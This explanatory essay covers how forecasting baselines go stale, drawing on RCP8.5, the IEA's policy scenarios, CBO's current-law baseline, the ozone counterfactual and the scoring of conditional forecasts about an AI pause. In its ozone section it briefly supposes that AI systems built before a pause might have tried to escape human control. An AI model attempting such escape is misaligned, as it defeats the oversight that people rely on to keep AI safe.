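A question about a stop on 1 March 2027 clearly goes out of date the next day, when everyone will know whether governments ordered one. Most baselines go out of date less obviously. A forecaster assumes that "current policy" will continue, the policy changes, and people keep quoting her number. Climate researchers, energy analysts and budget officials have used baselines for decades and have often had this problem.

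### "Business as usual" in climate research

Climate modellers have to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit, so they share a few standard pathways. RCP8.5 was the highest of four that they adopted in about 2011. The 8.5 is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, that the pathway reaches by 2100. RCP8.5 included no policies to cut emissions, which made it a natural comparison for pathways with such policies. Many researchers came to call it "business as usual".

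Hausfather (2019) pointed out in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that the name "business as usual" suggests RCP8.5 is the likely outcome if society makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. But a world without climate policy could develop in many ways, and critics doubted that it would burn as much coal as RCP8.5 assumed. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy.

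The climate scientist Michael Mann objected on the day their article came out. In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020), he noted that a newspaper opinion piece "highly dismissive" of rapid emission cuts had relied on an earlier version of the argument. That is a reason to present a lower estimate carefully, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

Other researchers defended RCP8.5 by comparing it with an International Energy Agency scenario in which current energy policies continue. By 2050, RCP8.5 would overshoot that scenario's cumulative emissions by about 235 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, while RCP4.5, a lower pathway, would undershoot them by about 386 billion. The defenders added that climate models leave out some feedbacks from living things, so a high pathway might be the best guide to warming until mid-century. Critics replied that newer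 pathways with lower emissions fitted the near-term figures much better. Using extra coal to stand in for missing feedbacks might also give roughly the right warming for the wrong reason, and would mislead anyone who used the pathway to test a coal policy.

In *BAU wow wow*, a post on the blog RealClimate, Gavin (2020) was happy for people to drop the term "business as usual" but thought doing so was "just not very substantive". Similarly, an AI forecaster who replaces the phrase "by default" still has to say which policies she assumes.

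The newest climate pathways use separate scenarios for two purposes that RCP8.5 had served at once, exploring high emissions and providing a baseline. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judge that the emissions in RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible", given cheaper renewables, new climate policies and recent emission trends. Their High scenario has lower emissions and explores what would happen if governments rolled back existing climate policies. They expressly deny that it is business as usual. Their Medium scenario keeps the policies that governments were implementing in 2025 and ignores pledges not backed by policy, so researchers can measure new policies against it.

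Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios and don't call any of them the most likely, not even the Medium one. They also acknowledge that views on plausibility change. The previous set of scenarios took from 2015 to 2020 to get from emissions data to the final climate model runs, and by then several of the years they projected had already passed.

Even with lower emissions in the highest scenario, warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 because of uncertainty about the climate, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary by IAMC, an association of scenario modellers.

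The choice of baseline also determines how much credit climate policy gets. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* compares the new Medium scenario with the average of many no-policy baselines, which gives about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. By that measure, policy and technology have reduced expected warming by around 0.7°C, whereas the reduction measured from RCP8.5 would be 1.7°C. The extra degree comes entirely from the higher baseline, although nobody knows exactly how much warming there would have been without climate policy. Similarly, an AI forecaster who exaggerates the risk of development without a pause will give later safety measures too much credit.

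### Which policies are current?

The IEA publishes two scenarios that differ in what they count as policy. According to its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025), the Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already written into law and regulation. The Stated Policies Scenario adds measures that governments have formally proposed but not adopted, and official strategies that indicate where policy is heading. The IEA's *Context and scenario design* states that neither is a forecast, and that even the Stated Policies Scenario doesn't assume governments will meet their aspirational targets.

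Down To Earth's *COP31* reports that in the 2026 edition of the IEA's annual outlook, current policies lead to around 2.9°C of warming by 2100 and stated policies to about 2.5°C. The announced policies account for only part of the 0.4°C difference, because the Current Policies Scenario also assumes that poor infrastructure, scarce finance and other obstacles slow the spread of new technology, while the Stated Policies Scenario assumes lower barriers. The IEA therefore warns against reading the Current Policies Scenario as business as usual, which would mean that clean technology keeps spreading where it is already spreading fast.

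The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020 and brought it back in 2025, and people disagree about why. The agency says it dropped the scenario because of the upheaval of the pandemic. The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025) reports that the decision followed complaints from campaigners that the scenario understated the growth of renewables. In July 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the IEA's modelling of a peak in fossil fuel use "total nonsense" and threatened to withdraw support from the agency, which gets 14% of its budget from the United States.

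The restored scenario showed oil and gas demand rising for another 25 years. The IEA denied acting under American pressure, but Carbon Brief's *IEA* says the scenario returned after pressure from the Trump administration. The agency published both scenarios, so readers could see how much the choice between them mattered. Its head, Fatih Birol, said it assigned no probabilities to either.

By March 2026, war with Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's traded oil. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* reports that many countries revised their energy plans. Daily Sabah's *No going back 'to way it was before' Iran war's energy shock* reports that Birol saw no "credible pathway" back to the way things were. For its 2026 outlook, the IEA moved the cut-off for its Current Policies Scenario to August 2026. It also added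 a separate scenario in which governments respond more strongly to the crisis, rather than building that response into the other two.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has less freedom in setting its baseline, because statutes specify most of the rules. It projects federal spending, taxes and debt over the next decade on the assumption that current laws generally stay in place. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, the projections "are not predictions" and serve as a benchmark for proposed laws. If CBO instead assumed that Congress would extend a tax cut, a bill to extend it would appear to cost nothing.

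Even a "current law" baseline requires interpretation. *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline*, from the budget watchdog CRFB, explains that the baseline differs in several ways from what would happen if Congress passed no new laws. Concord Coalition's *Understanding the CBO Baseline* finds the rules for expiring laws especially unsatisfactory. For example, CBO generally lets temporary tax cuts end on schedule but assumes large benefit programmes continue after their legal authority runs out. An AI forecaster would face a similar choice if a government passed a two-year moratorium, and should say whether the baseline assumes it will lapse.

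### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast defeats itself when people act on it and thereby make it false. Take the researcher from the opening example, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% without a pause and 10% with one. Suppose that governments read her work, and that the chance of a pause equals whatever overall risk she publishes. If she publishes 40%, there is a 40% chance of a pause, and the overall risk is:

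0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.28

Her forecast was too high because people believed it. But if she publishes 28%, governments worry less and the risk rises to almost 32%. Only one number, q, remains correct after everyone has read it:

q = 0.10q + 0.40(1 − q), so q = 0.40 / 1.30 ≈ 0.31

Real governments don't respond so neatly, but anyone giving an all-things-considered forecast has to allow for the response to it. A forecast of 40% risk without a pause stays correct if publishing it changes only the chance of a pause. If publishing it also frightens companies into being more careful, the risk without a pause falls and the 40% becomes too high.

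The ozone layer shows that a warning can be sound even if the disaster never comes. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which, together with later agreements, largely ended their production.

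Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated the world these agreements avoided, assuming that nobody ever regulated ozone-destroying chemicals and that their production grew by 3% a year. Their model linked chemistry, radiation and the movement of air, so ozone loss could change temperatures and winds, which then affected the remaining ozone.

In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then falls to almost zero within five years. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin has more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

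Scientists had checked the chemistry behind the original warning in laboratories and in the atmosphere. That is better evidence for judging the warning than the ozone layer of 2020, which on its own might make it look like a false alarm. The exact losses are less certain because they depend on the assumed 3% annual growth in production. At that rate production doubles about every 23 years, and companies might have found substitutes without a treaty. A baseline with slower growth would show a smaller loss by 2065.

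AI forecasters have no theory as well tested as ozone chemistry. If governments pause AI and the next decade passes safely, supporters will say the pause prevented a catastrophe, and critics will say none was coming. The safe decade would fit both claims, but evidence about how a catastrophe would have happened could help settle the dispute. For example, it would help to know whether the strongest systems built before the pause had tried to escape human control.

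### Scoring a no-pause forecast

A forecast conditional on no pause can be scored only if no pause happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% risk of catastrophe over ten years without a pause, and another gives 40%. Ten years pass with neither a pause nor a catastrophe. Their scores are 0.05² = 0.0025 and 0.40² = 0.16, so the first forecaster looks far better. But the second had also thought a safe decade more likely than not. A reader who began with equal confidence in the two should now favour the first by only 61% to 39%:

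0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

The record also favours optimists, since no one would be around to score the forecasts after human extinction. Forecasters can partly avoid this by making no-pause forecasts about smaller, nearer-term events, such as whether AI agents will cause more than $1 billion of damage by the end of 2028 if governments order no pause before then. Repeated failure on such questions would be a reason to doubt that someone can forecast extinction, though success wouldn't prove that they can.

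A pause may also begin partway through the forecast period. If the second forecaster had published her 40% as a steady risk of about 5% a year, and governments paused AI after four years, readers could still score her on those four. Her risk for that part of the period would be:

1 − 0.60^(4/10) ≈ 0.18

This test is possible only if she gave yearly figures in advance. If she expected the danger to come late, the pause also removes the years she was most worried about, so the test misses the most important part of her forecast.

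### How to revise a baseline

A forecaster who wrote in January 2026 that AI companies would "keep to their current policies" was assuming, among other things, that Anthropic would keep its pledge to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic dropped the pledge the following month, and the leading developers adopted new safeguards after the companies' halts that summer. By December, "current policies" meant different policies, though the forecast might not have changed.

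To prevent this, she can date her policy assumptions, as the IEA does. "Policies that governments and leading companies were carrying out on 1 December 2026" is much clearer than "current policies". She should also state whether announced measures count and what happens when temporary ones expire.

She can also name in advance the events that will make her review the baseline, such as:

- a government passes or repeals a law that limits the training of AI systems
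- a leading company adopts or abandons a commitment about when it will stop training
- countries sign an agreement to restrict AI development, or one collapses
- a pause begins, under whichever definition she uses
- a breakthrough she left out becomes likely enough to change her estimate noticeably.

A yearly review would catch gradual changes that no single event marks. The release of a surprisingly capable model doesn't put the baseline out of date, because it changes what a forecaster should believe about AI but not her policy assumptions. She should also keep the old baseline after replacing it, since readers need it to score her earlier forecasts and she needs it to estimate the effect of the new policies.

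A forecaster who publishes a revision should report a change of baseline separately from a change of belief. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) says its reports usually describe how new projections differ from the previous ones. It conventionally sorts the differences by cause (new laws, the economy or technical revisions), so a reader can tell whether a projected deficit grew because Congress acted or because CBO revised its estimates.

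Suppose a forecaster reports in June that the risk of catastrophe by 2040 is 50% under the policies in force. In December she decides to count announced policies too, including a licensing law that the government proposed in May. She had always thought the law would reduce the risk to 40%, so she now reports 40%. The law hasn't passed, AI is no safer, and she has learned nothing new, so the estimate fell ten points only because she redefined the baseline. A journalist comparing her two reports could easily conclude that AI had become less dangerous.

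A redefinition can even hide bad news. Suppose that by December she had also seen safety research go badly, and had become more worried whichever policies she assumed:

| Date of estimate | Policies in force in June | Same policies plus the proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| June | 50% | 40% |
| December | 56% | 45% |

Her published figure falls from 50% to 45%, although she has become more pessimistic on both baselines. If she applies her new beliefs to the old baseline first, her estimate rises by six points, and switching baselines then lowers it by 11. If she switches baselines first, her estimate falls by ten points and then rises by five when she applies her new beliefs. Both ways of splitting the change are correct, so she should choose one and use it every time, or publish all four numbers.
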